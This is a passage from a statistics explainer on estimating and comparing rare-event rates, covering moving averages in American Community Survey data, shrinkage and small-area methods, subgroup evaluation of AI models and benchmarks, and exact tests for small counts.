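A fixed window gives a single rate. A moving average recalculates the rate each period, adding the newest data and dropping the oldest. The Pennsylvania Department of Health suggests this as an alternative to a single multi-year rate, and shows how to get five three-year rates from the seven years 1980 to 1986. The five rates look smoother on a graph than the seven yearly rates, but seven years contain only two three-year periods that don't overlap. One year with unusually many deaths can raise three successive rates and look like a lasting problem.

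Overlap also makes changes hard to interpret. Let *y*₁ to *y*₄ be four yearly rates. The difference between two successive three-year averages is

(*y*₂ + *y*₃ + *y*₄)/3 − (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)/3 = (*y*₄ − *y*₁)/3

When one three-year average is subtracted from the next, the two shared years cancel out, leaving a third of the change over three years. Beaghen, McElroy and colleagues (2012), in *Interpretation and Use of American Community Survey Multiyear Estimates*, warn that people may read the difference between the 2000–2004 and 2001–2005 averages as the change from 2004 to 2005, when it comes from comparing 2000 with 2005.

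A moving average also makes a sudden change look gradual. In an example from the National Research Council, poverty stays at 10% for five years, jumps to 13% in the sixth and remains there. The three-year average is 11% in the sixth year, 12% in the seventh and 13% in the eighth. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that poverty rose by one percentage point a year through the eighth year, although the whole increase happened in the sixth.

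The difference between overlapping averages can look more precise than it is. If a yearly rate has a standard error of σ, the difference between successive five-year averages has a standard error of only 0.28σ. But that difference is a fifth of the change between two single years five years apart, and the full change has a standard error of 1.41σ. The National Research Council concludes that differences between overlapping averages are generally not useful. The difference between two five-year averages with no years in common has a standard error of 0.63σ. The American Community Survey now has four non-overlapping five-year periods, starting with 2005–2009 (Iowa Data Center, *U.S. Census Bureau Releases 2020-2024 ACS 5-Year Estimates*, 2026).

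An analyst can give old data less weight instead of dropping them abruptly. In exponential smoothing, each period counts λ times as much as the one after it, where λ is between 0 and 1. With a long history, the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) periods, and the average age of the data is λ/(1 − λ) periods. For example, if the periods are months and λ is 5/7, each month counts about 71% as much as the next. The weighted average is then as precise as an unweighted average of six months, and the average age of the data is 2.5 months.

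An ordinary six-month window also has an average age of 2.5 months. For any λ, a fixed window with the same precision has exactly the same average age, so declining weights have no advantage under a steady trend. They respond faster at first to a sudden change. One month after the rate changes, the weighted average reflects 29% of the change and the six-month window reflects 17%. After three months, the shares are 64% and 50%. After six months, the window reflects the full change and the weighted average reflects 87%. Declining weights also do slightly better when a rate wanders. In the hospital example with random steps, the typical error is 0.031 points with the best weights and 0.033 with the best window.

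The National Research Council considered declining weights for the survey's five-year estimates. Its example gives the latest year a weight of 0.47 and the earlier ones 0.25, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.06. Compared with equal weights, these increase the variance by 56% and reduce the average age of the data from two years to one. A three-year average has about the same variance and the same average age. The Census Bureau chose equal weights and made the period average its official target. One reason was that the survey needs a single set of weights for hundreds of characteristics, and any weights aimed at a single year would give badly biased results for some of them.

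### How the American Community Survey chooses

The American Community Survey replaced the detailed questionnaire that a sample of US households used to receive with each ten-yearly census. It samples about three million addresses a year according to Beaghen and colleagues. This is plenty for a state but not for a village, so the length of the window depends on an area's population. The Census Bureau's *Using 1-Year or 5-Year American Community Survey Data* gives the rules:

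| Series | Areas covered | Data years |
|---|---|---|
| 1-year estimates | 65,000 people or more | 2005 onwards |
| 1-year supplemental estimates (simplified tables) | 20,000 or more | 2014 onwards |
| 3-year estimates | 20,000 or more | 2005–2007 to 2011–2013 |
| 5-year estimates | All areas | 2005–2009 onwards |

In its handbook for federal agencies, the Census Bureau reports that 26% of counties are large enough for the standard 1-year estimates and 59% for the supplemental 1-year estimates. The other 41% have only 5-year estimates. For areas with a choice, the bureau recommends 1-year data when up-to-date figures matter more than precise ones, and 5-year data otherwise. It offers no formula and calls the decision a matter of judgment.

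The Census Bureau said it ended the 3-year series because its budget was tight and it preferred to spend on the quality of the whole survey. *The ACS 3-year Demographic Estimates Are History*, from APDU, an association of public data users, reported that restoring the series would have cost an estimated $2.4 million. Towns of 20,000 to 65,000 people lost a useful compromise, since a 3-year average lags half as far behind a steady trend as a 5-year one. An analyst can still average three years of supplemental estimates, but only for the characteristics in the simplified tables.

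In Lake County, Illinois, the share of people speaking Spanish at home rose from 13.1% in 2000 to 16.8% in 2005, and the pooled estimates lagged behind. For the periods ending in 2005, Beaghen and colleagues report a 3-year estimate of 15.9% and a 5-year estimate of 15.1%. The rise averaged 0.74 points a year, so by the bias formula the 3-year estimate should be 0.74 points too low and the 5-year estimate 1.48 points too low. That gives 16.1% and 15.3%, close to the reported figures. Beaghen and colleagues recommend the 1-year estimate for this county, which has about 700,000 residents and a strong trend.

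Population thresholds apply to the whole area, so they are a poor guide to the precision of a subgroup's rate. Sevier County in Tennessee had about 77,000 residents, enough for 1-year estimates, but only around 1,900 single-mother families. The poverty rate of these families had a standard error of 13 percentage points with one year of data, 6.8 with three and 4.9 with five. The 5-year figure is a better estimate of the current rate unless its bias exceeds √(13² − 4.9²), or 12 points. The 5-year figure lags by two years, so the poverty rate would have to change by more than 6 points a year for the 1-year figure to be better.

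The handbook *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* uses child poverty in Rice County, Minnesota, to show how pooling improves precision. The interval is 1.4% to 9.4% for 2015 and 12.8% to 19.2% for 2011–2015. The 5-year interval is a little narrower, but the two don't overlap, even though 2015 is one of the five years. Either child poverty fell sharply in 2015 or that year's sample was unusual. If the 5-year figure is roughly the average of the yearly ones, the other four years must have averaged about 19%. It isn't obvious which estimate a county official should use, but the yearly figures for surrounding areas might help to decide.

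Mixing windows of different lengths can create false differences between areas. Beaghen and colleagues imagine a state that divides $10 million among 34 counties by their number of residents with limited English, at a time when that number is rising. If each county uses its most recent estimate, the smallest counties have to use 5-year averages, which lag behind the rise, and together they get $34,080. If all counties use 5-year averages, the smallest get $36,883. The proposed compromise uses 5-year data to divide the money among groups of small, medium and large counties, then the latest available data to divide it within each group.

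McElroy, Titova and Nagaraja (2011), in *Quantifying Discrepancies Between Diverse Multi-Year Estimates*, warn against treating a multi-year figure as an estimate for either the last year or the middle one. Treating it as a middle-year estimate is correct when the rate changes linearly over time, but few users can tell whether it does. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the 1-year estimates of the share of people speaking Spanish at home rose and then fell, while the 5-year estimates kept rising.

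The thresholds still applied when the bureau released the 2025 data in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Release 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates Thursday* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the release was six weeks late and that new privacy rules may force the bureau to withhold more detail about small communities. The Census Bureau (2026) planned to publish the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027.

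### When the mix of people changes

A pooled rate can also mislead when no subgroup's rate has changed. Suppose a hospital's patients under 65 have a fall rate of 1 per 1,000 and its older patients 10 per 1,000, in both of two years. Only the mix of patients changes:

| | Patients under 65 | Patients 65 and over | Falls | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 1.9 |
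| Second year | 7,000 | 3,000 | 7 + 30 = 37 | 3.7 |
| Both years | 16,000 | 4,000 | 16 + 40 = 56 | 2.8 |

The overall rate nearly doubles even though the rate in each patient group is unchanged. If both groups' rates had fallen by a tenth, the overall rate would still have risen from 1.9 to 3.3. The pooled rate of 2.8 is a correct average for the two years, but it is too low for the hospital's current patients.

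The remedy is to pool within each subgroup and then weight the subgroup rates by the current mix. Here that gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per 1,000. The standard error is 0.51 per 1,000, compared with 0.61 for the second year alone, so the older data still help. The National Research Council suggests a similar method for estimating how many people in a fast-growing county have some characteristic. The analyst multiplies each subgroup's multi-year rate by its latest population and adds the results. This assumes stable rates within subgroups and requires a reliable count of each subgroup's current population, which is often missing below the county level.

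Growth also affects how old a subgroup's pooled data are. Suppose the rate in two groups falls from 4 per 1,000 in the first year to 2 per 1,000 in the second. One group grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people and the other shrinks from 3,000 to 1,000. The growing group has 4 + 6 = 10 expected events among its 4,000 observations, a pooled rate of 2.5 per 1,000. The shrinking group has 12 + 2 = 14 expected events, a pooled rate of 3.5 per 1,000. The growing group looks safer only because more of its data come from the safer year. Averaging the two yearly rates with equal weights gives 3 per 1,000 for both groups, but these estimates are somewhat less precise.

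### People followed for different lengths of time

In all these examples, a pooled rate is at least a correct average over the period. It may not be when the rate is the risk of an event by a certain age and some people are still too young for their outcome to be known. Medical researchers usually handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each age, it calculates the share of people still under observation who get through that age without the event. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the probability of getting through that age without the event.

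Hansen, Overgaard and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends*, show that pooling people born in different years gives wrong estimates when the risk depends on year of birth. The method assumes that people still under observation are representative of those who are not, but in a study that ends on a fixed date, only people born early can contribute data at older ages. Suppose that among 10,000 people born early, 10 get a diagnosis before age 10 and another 90 between 10 and 20, because doctors only began to use the diagnosis widely in those later years. Among 10,000 people born ten years later, 80 get it before age 10, and the study ends when they reach that age. The pooled estimate adds the average childhood risk of 45 per 10,000 to the later risk of about 90 per 10,000, which comes from the older group alone. The total is about 135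 per 10,000, but the older group's actual risk by age 20 was 100 per 10,000.

Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on everyone born in Denmark from 1980 to 2007, followed until the end of 2013. For hyperkinetic disorder, which largely corresponds to ADHD, the pooled estimate was 326 per 10,000 by age 33 (using a variant of the method that allows for deaths). No single birth year had exceeded 229 per 10,000 by the end of the study. The pooled figure could still be right if younger people were later diagnosed in adulthood as often as the oldest ones had been. Hansen and colleagues doubt this, because part of the increase among the young may reflect earlier diagnosis.

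The pooled estimate can also be too low. In one of their simulated examples, half the people have twice the event rate of the others but leave observation halfway through. The true share with an event by the end is 51%, but the pooled estimate approaches 46% because it relies entirely on the low-risk half for the later period.

If comparing birth years shows a trend, Hansen and colleagues recommend presenting a separate curve for each birth year. If the risk in one birth year is the same multiple of the risk in another at every age, a proportional hazards model can use that ratio to extend the younger groups' curves. Nobody can check this assumption at ages the younger groups haven't reached, and a shift towards earlier diagnosis would violate it.

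A simpler summary is the average risk of a diagnosis before the study ended, which for hyperkinetic disorder was 182 per 10,000 in the longer Danish study. When nobody drops out early, this is the number of people diagnosed divided by the total number of people, so it avoids the problem with the pooled curve. But it depends on the dates of the study. For Danish children born from 1990 to 2007 and followed until the end of 2011, it was only 139 per 10,000, because they were younger on average when the study ended. The Finnish figure for those dates is 129. Comparing it with 182 instead of 139 would make a small difference between the countries look large.

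## Can a subgroup borrow information from other groups and earlier periods?

An estimate for a subgroup can use data from other subgroups as well as from the subgroup's own past, but this raises the same problem of bias. Partial pooling is a compromise between a separate rate for each subgroup and one common rate for everyone, which would ignore any real differences. It moves each subgroup's rate towards a value predicted from other data. This movement, called shrinkage, is larger when the subgroup has less data of its own.

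### The gamma-Poisson estimate

The simplest version for rare events assumes that true rates vary between subgroups according to a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. This distribution is the prior. Its mean is *a*/*b* and its standard deviation is √*a*/*b*. A subgroup with true rate θ then has *y* events in *n* observations, and *y* follows a Poisson distribution. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data gives

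θ^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*b*θ) × θ^*y* × e^(−*n*θ) = θ^(*a* + *y* − 1) × e^(−(*b* + *n*)θ)

This is another gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *y* and *b* + *n*, and its mean is the shrunken estimate:

(*a* + *y*) / (*b* + *n*)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *b* observations containing *a* events. The estimate is a weighted average of the subgroup's observed rate, with weight *n*/(*b* + *n*), and the prior mean, with weight *b*/(*b* + *n*).

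Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 4,000, so that the average rate is 0.1% and the standard deviation between subgroups is 0.05 percentage points. A subgroup with 2 events in 500 observations has an observed rate of 0.4%, but its shrunken rate is 6/4,500, or 0.13%. A subgroup with 20 events in 5,000 has the same observed rate and a shrunken rate of 24/9,000, or 0.27%. The observed rate has a weight of 11% in the first subgroup and 56% in the second.

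If the prior is correct, the mean squared error over many subgroups is (*a*/*b*)/(*b* + *n*), compared with (*a*/*b*)/*n* for separate rates. The table gives the square roots of these, in percentage points:

| Observations in the subgroup | Separate rate | Common rate of 0.1% | Gamma-Poisson estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.014 |

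With 500 observations, shrinkage cuts the typical error by two-thirds, but assuming 0.1% for every subgroup would do almost as well, because the subgroup's own data add very little. Shrinkage also narrows the 95% interval for 2 events in 500, from 0.05%–1.44% with the exact method to 0.05%–0.26%. Nearly all of that narrowing comes from the prior, so the narrower interval is reliable only if this subgroup resembles the others.

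### Learning the prior from the data

An analyst can choose *a* and *b* from outside knowledge, as with the fixed priors used for intervals. Empirical Bayes methods instead estimate them from the counts in all the subgroups. If each subgroup has *n* observations, the average count is μ = *na*/*b*, and the variance of the counts is

μ + μ²/*a*

The first term comes from Poisson chance and the second from real differences in the rates. Dividing by μ gives a variance-to-mean ratio of 1 + μ/*a*. The analyst calculates this ratio from the data, solves for *a*, and then gets *b* from the average rate.

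This works badly when events are few. With 20 subgroups of 500 observations and the prior above, the average count is 0.5 and the expected ratio is 1.125. Without real differences, the expected ratio would be 1, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the real differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In about 45% of datasets drawn from this prior, the ratio falls below 1, the estimated variation between subgroups is zero, and every subgroup gets the same estimated rate. The excess of 0.125 would be twice its standard error only with more than 500 subgroups. With 5,000 observations in each subgroup, the expected ratio is 2.25, and 20 subgroups are usually enough to show that the rates differ.

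Empirical Bayes then treats the estimated *a* and *b* as if they were known exactly. A full hierarchical model instead gives them a prior and averages over all the values that fit the data. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, a study of school test scores, note that this generally produces better-calibrated intervals. But the analyst has to choose the extra prior. When they compared five priors for the variation between 78 countries, four gave almost identical results. The fifth, which favoured large differences, roughly doubled the estimated variation in how immigrant students performed relative to others. They warn that the choice has more influence when there are fewer groups. It probably also has more influence when events are rare, since each group then provides less information about how much the rates vary.

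### The Fay-Herriot model

Shrinking every subgroup towards the same average wastes information if something is known about the subgroups. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a method for estimating incomes in small places, and their model became a standard tool of small-area estimation, the branch of statistics that deals with areas or groups too small for reliable separate estimates. It has two parts:

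- observed rate = true rate + sampling error, with variance σ²
- true rate = regression prediction + deviation, with variance *A*

The regression predicts the rate from known characteristics, such as an area's age profile or average income. The estimate is

prediction + [*A* / (*A* + σ²)] × (observed rate − prediction)

A large sample makes σ² small, so the estimate stays close to the observed rate. Good predictors make *A* small, so the estimate moves closer to the prediction. The model needs only each area's estimate, its standard error and the predictors, so an analyst can use it without access to individual records.

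The formula treats σ² as known, but analysts usually estimate it from the same sparse data. The table shows the errors this can cause when a subgroup has 500 observations, the predicted rate is 0.1%, and the true deviations have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points.

| Events in 500 | Observed rate | Gamma-Poisson estimate | Fay-Herriot estimate, with σ² from the subgroup's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
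| 0 | 0% | 0.089% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.111% | 0.106% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.133% | 0.109% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.311% | 0.112% |

With no events, the calculated sampling variance σ² is zero, so there is no shrinkage where shrinkage is most needed. With ten events, twenty times the predicted number, σ² is so large that the observed rate gets almost no weight. Calculating σ² from the predicted rate, as 0.1%/500, fixes both problems. The weight on the observed rate is then 11% whatever the count, and the results are the same as the gamma-Poisson estimates.

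### Power priors and the Kalman filter

The same approach can bring in a subgroup's earlier data without counting them in full. A power prior raises the probability of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1. For Poisson counts, each old event and observation then counts as α of a new one. Suppose a subgroup has 2 events in 500 observations this year and had 3 in 3,000 in earlier years. With α = 0.5 and no other prior information, the estimate is (2 + 1.5)/(500 + 1,500), or 0.175%. Ignoring the old data would give 0.4%, and pooling them fully would give 0.143%. The declining weights of exponential smoothing are a power prior in which α is smaller for older periods.

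Choosing α in advance requires a guess about how much the rate has changed. Dynamic borrowing instead estimates this from the data, giving the old data more weight if they agree with the new and less if they conflict. Yavuz and Kaplan describe one such method, commensurate priors, which include a parameter for how well the historical and current results agree.

Another approach is to model how the rate changes. A Kalman filter updates its estimate each time new data arrive. It first projects last year's estimate forward to get a prediction for this year, with variance *P*. It then combines the prediction with this year's observed rate, which has sampling variance σ²:

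new estimate = prediction + [*P* / (*P* + σ²)] × (observed rate − prediction)

This is the Fay-Herriot formula with a prediction based on the group's past. The new estimate has variance *P*σ²/(*P* + σ²), and the filter increases this variance before the next prediction to allow for further change. The modified Kalman filter, developed for US health surveys, assumes a straight-line trend for each group. *The Modified Kalman Filter Macro* (Setodji, Lockwood and colleagues, 2011) describes the deviations from this trend as autoregressive, meaning that each year's deviation depends partly on the previous year's.

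In the original evaluation, *Improving Disparity Estimates for Rare Racial/Ethnic Groups with Trend Estimation*, Elliott, McCaffrey and colleagues (2009) applied the filter to National Health Interview Survey data from 1997 to 2004 for two groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, and Chinese Americans. For 18 of 19 health outcomes, it reduced the error of current-year estimates by 20% to 35% in both groups, which they equate to a sample 56% to 135% larger. Although the groups were rare, the outcomes were not necessarily rare within them.

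The National Center for Health Statistics later extended the filter to handle curved trends and unevenly spaced surveys. The new version also averages over seven models of the trend, some shared between groups and some separate, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. *Evaluation of an Enhanced Modified Kalman Filter Approach for Estimating Health Outcomes* (Rossen, Talih and colleagues, 2024) tested it by treating the full 2019–2021 survey as the true population and drawing repeated subsamples of 40%, 20% and 10%. The paper compared estimates of diabetes and smoking for 12 combinations of age and race. On average, the filter's error was 39% to 51% of the direct estimate's.

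Rossen and colleagues report gains equivalent to as much as a 419% increase in sample size, but this figure isn't comparable with those in Elliott and colleagues' earlier evaluation. Elliott and colleagues follow the usual rule that halving the error takes four times the sample. Rossen and colleagues divide one error by the other, so halving the error counts as doubling the sample. By the usual rule, their largest gain would be about 2,600%.

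That gain is for 19 Hispanic adults aged 65 and over. The filter estimated their diabetes rate at 22.0%, with an interval from 13.6% to 30.4%, but the rate in the full survey was 33.9%. The gain looks large because it is based on the 4.3-point error implied by the filter's own model, when the actual difference was 11.9 points, so such figures need to be interpreted with care.

The other diabetes results follow a similar pattern. Of the filter's 36 intervals (12 groups at three sample sizes), eight missed the full-survey rate, all of them too low, compared with two of the direct intervals. Six of the eight were for Black and Hispanic adults aged 65 and over, the two groups with the highest rates, so the filter did worst on the groups that stood out most. The comparison somewhat favors the direct estimates. The full-survey rate for older Hispanic adults comes from only 184 people and has a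 standard error of about 4 points, and the direct estimates share part of that error because they use some of the same people.

The closest this test came to a rare outcome was diabetes among adults aged 18 to 49, at about 3% in all four racial groups. The filter did well there. In the smallest subsample, 33 Black adults with about 1.2 expected cases, the filter estimated 4.3% and the direct method 6.2%, compared with a full-survey rate of 3.7%. But the four groups' true rates were between 2.9% and 3.7%, so borrowing across groups could do little harm.

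In simulations of obesity trends, Rossen and colleagues found that borrowing information increased the equivalent sample size by 12% to 69% when all groups followed the same trend, but only by 9% to 27% when each group had its own slope.

### Tests on AI systems and school exams

Subgroups shrink quickly when they combine several characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders give 32 groups. In a sample of 5,000 patients, eight groups had fewer than ten people, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

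Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the 32 observed rates, with terms for race, age and gender, clinical information, and a separate term for each group. A penalty on the size of the terms controls the shrinkage. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the separate rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting. They also estimate a common variance for individual observations and divide it by each group's size, which avoids the zero-variance problem in the Fay-Herriot example.

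They drew 20 samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the James-Stein estimator (an older shrinkage method) were about equally accurate, and all were much more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and kept roughly the right coverage. The outcomes were not rare, though. The model selected 20% of patients for extra care, so even a group of 25 would have about five events.

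The same problem arises when a benchmark for large language models covers many topics with few questions each. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a version of the Fay-Herriot formula in which a machine-learning model makes the prediction. They took small samples of questions from existing benchmarks, estimated the accuracy of four language models on each topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on all the questions. They repeated this 1,000 times. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than for separate estimates for each topic and 20% lower than for the machine-learning predictions alone.

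| Questions per topic | Mean squared error of predictions alone, relative to separate estimates | Mean squared error of empirical Bayes, relative to separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The method did not always help. On text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, where most topics had many questions, its mean squared error was 60% higher than that of separate estimates. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most had at least 90% coverage. But the method guarantees coverage only on average over all topics, so coverage for one unusual topic could be much lower. Fogliato and colleagues warn that this can mislead anyone who tests a claim about a particular topic. They measured accuracy and similar scores, which track common outcomes rather than rare events.

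Yavuz and Kaplan examined borrowing between groups that differ. Their method, a form of dynamic borrowing, uses a regression in which every coefficient can vary between areas, and estimates separately how much each one varies. It therefore borrows more for relationships that are similar everywhere and less for those that aren't. Using simulated maths scores for racial groups in US states, they compared it with a conventional model that lets only the overall level vary between areas. All the groups had fewer than 62 sampled students, the minimum for publication in the national assessment.

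| States | Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Conventional | 72% | 5.2 |
| Similar | Dynamic borrowing | 93% | 10.8 |
| Different | Conventional | 50% | 7.5 |
| Different | Dynamic borrowing | 93% | 10.7 |

The conventional model's intervals sometimes had very poor coverage. For American Indian and Alaska Native students in South Carolina, they never contained the true average, while dynamic borrowing's intervals contained it 98% of the time. But dynamic borrowing had larger errors overall, mostly in groups of three students or fewer. When states differed, its average error in those groups was 22 points, compared with 8 for the conventional model. The simulation had placed the true averages of those groups near the overall mean, which favours heavy shrinkage. In groups of more than 30 students, dynamic borrowing had the smaller error,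 5.2 points compared with 6.4.

In a second test, on international maths scores from 78 countries, dynamic borrowing gave intervals 28% narrower than direct estimates for groups of 30 students or fewer. Almost all of these intervals overlapped the direct ones, compared with about a third of the conventional model's. But an ordinary hierarchical model whose coefficients could all vary between countries did nearly as well, so the improvement came from that flexibility, not the special prior. Test scores also vary from student to student, so 30 of them are much more informative than 30 observations of an event with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which will almost always all be zeros.

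### The group that truly differs

The main objection to shrinkage is that it hides the subgroups people most need to find. Herlihy and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they applied their regression to speech-recognition systems. The systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women, and the regression moved both groups' error rates towards the average. It moved them further when each speaker, rather than each recording, counted as one observation, because that left 105 observations instead of 4,282.

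The effect can be much larger for rare events. Suppose one subgroup has a true rate of 0.4% and the analyst uses the gamma prior with a mean of 0.1%.

| Observations | Average shrunken estimate | Typical error of the shrunken estimate (points) | Typical error of the separate rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.13% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.20% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.27% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
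| 50,000 | 0.38% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Above about 570 observations, shrinkage increases the error for this subgroup. Below that, the typical errors are similar in size, but the separate rate is too high in some samples and too low in others, while the shrunken rate is almost always too low. With 500 observations, the shrunken rate has only a 5% chance of being 0.2% or more, even though the subgroup's true rate is four times the average.

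Separate rates aren't a reliable way to find the subgroup either. It has a 59% chance of producing two or more events in 500 observations, an observed rate of at least 0.4%. Among 100 ordinary subgroups with a true rate of 0.1%, about nine will do the same by chance. Investigating every subgroup that reaches 0.4% would therefore produce mostly false alarms. Shrinkage prevents many of these, but also makes the subgroup whose rate is actually high harder to detect.

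Shrinkage also changes which subgroups appear at the ends of a ranking. Separate rates put small subgroups at both ends, as with the kidney-cancer map, whereas shrunken rates put mostly large subgroups there, even if true rates vary just as much among small ones. In the gamma-Poisson example, the estimates for subgroups of 500 vary less than half as much as those for subgroups of 5,000.

Better predictors are one answer to this objection. If other information predicts a rate of 0.3% for the unusual subgroup, shrinking its estimate towards 0.3% does little harm. But such predictors may not exist. Fogliato and colleagues found that the content of the questions added little to their predictions, which mainly reflected how accurate each language model was overall. *Comparison of Small-Area Analysis Techniques for Estimating Prevalence by Race* found that regression seemed the best method for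 estimating disease rates in US counties, but simpler methods often did better when no county characteristic was related to the disease.

A model that only adds up the separate effects of characteristics also can't show that a combination of them is unusual. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether being both Black and male was associated with more speech-recognition errors than the two characteristics separately would suggest. They found strong evidence of this when they treated the recordings as independent, but none when they used one observation per speaker. They point out that the effect may still exist. Such a test would be even less likely to detect an effect if the events were rare.

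Another reply is to use a prior with heavier tails, meaning one that gives more probability to extreme rates. The gamma prior in the example gives a subgroup less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a rate above 0.4%, so it resists even good evidence of one. Suppose instead that 90% of subgroups follow this prior and 10% are unusual, with rates that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.4%. The observed rate is 0.4% in every row:

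| Data | Estimate with the gamma prior | Estimate with the mixed prior | Probability that the subgroup is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 500 | 0.13% | 0.18% | 18% |
| 8 events in 2,000 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 49% |
| 20 events in 5,000 | 0.27% | 0.37% | 79% |

The mixed prior largely solves the problem with 20 events but makes only a small difference with two. The result also depends on the assumed share of unusual subgroups. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate drops to 0.30% for 20 events and to 0.14% for two. Estimating the share from the data would require many subgroups with enough events to tell which are unusual.

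Dynamic borrowing has the same limitation, because it can reduce the weight of old data only if the conflict is visible. In the power-prior example, the observed rate was 0.4% this year and 0.1% in earlier years. Even if the true rate had not changed, two or more of the five events would fall in this year's 500 observations 15% of the time, so the data give little reason to borrow less. With ten times as many events and observations, the chance of such a large difference would be below 1 in 100,000, and the method would give the old data very little weight. But the subgroup would then have 20 events of its own and much less need to borrow.

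Whether to use shrinkage therefore depends on the purpose. It suits a health agency that publishes hundreds of rates and wants them to be as accurate as possible on average. It is a poor basis for declaring one subgroup safe, since the estimate may be low only because the other subgroups' rates are low. A report that assesses a single subgroup should therefore show its own count and exact interval next to the shrunken rate.

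## How much data does it take to tell two rates apart or notice a change?

When an analyst tests whether one group's rate is higher than another's, or whether a rate has risen since last year, both rates contain chance error. An analyst who makes many such comparisons, or repeats one every week, will find some differences that are due only to chance.

### Sample size for comparing two rare rates

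Suppose two groups have true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n* observations each. Under the Poisson model, the difference between the observed rates has variance (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the true rates are equal.

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. An estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting |*p*₁ − *p*₂| equal to 2.80 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the sample size for each group:

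*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*_α/2 is 1.96, *z*_β is 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. To tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, each group needs 7.85 × 0.003 / 0.001² observations, or about 23,500. The table shows other comparisons with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Higher rate | Observations in each group | Expected events in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
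| 1.2 in 1,000 | 432,000 | 432 and 518 |
| 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,500 | 78 and 118 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 7,850 | 8 and 24 |

If both rates were a tenth as high, each group would need ten times as many observations, but the expected numbers of events would stay the same. The formula relies on the normal distribution, so it slightly underestimates the sample size needed when events are few. With 23,500 observations in each group, an exact test has about 76% power.

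A small group needs fewer observations when the comparison group is so large that its rate is practically known. If the known rate is 1 in 1,000, detecting that a subgroup's rate is twice as high takes about 10,000 observations from the subgroup, which would contain about ten events at the known rate.

### Exact tests for small counts

When both counts are small, an analyst can avoid the normal approximation by treating the total number of events as fixed and looking at how they split between the groups. If the true rates are equal, each event falls in the first group with probability *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), so the first group's count follows a binomial distribution. The exact conditional test compares the observed count with that distribution, and it doesn't require knowing the common rate.

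If two groups are the same size and have the same underlying rate, each event is equally likely to fall in either group. If all five events fall in one group, the two-sided *p*-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction) is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six events it is 3.1%, which is significant.

| Events in one group | Smallest significant count in an equal-sized group |
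|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 23 |

The test also works when the groups differ in size. Suppose an AI model gives 2 harmful replies to 500 requests in one language and 10 to 24,500 requests in all others. The first language has 2% of the requests, so if the rates were equal, each of the 12 harmful replies would have a 2% chance of coming from it. The chance of two or more coming from it would be 2.3%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives 4.6%, so a rate almost ten times as high is only just significant at the 5% level. If the first language had one harmful reply instead of two, the one-sided probability would be 20%.

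Like the exact interval, the exact test is conservative because counts are whole numbers. When two groups of equal size each have three expected events, the test falsely detects a difference about 1.2% of the time, not 5%. Counting only half the probability of the observed split, as in the mid-P interval, brings the error rate closer to 5% but no longer guarantees that it stays below 5%.

### Why overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

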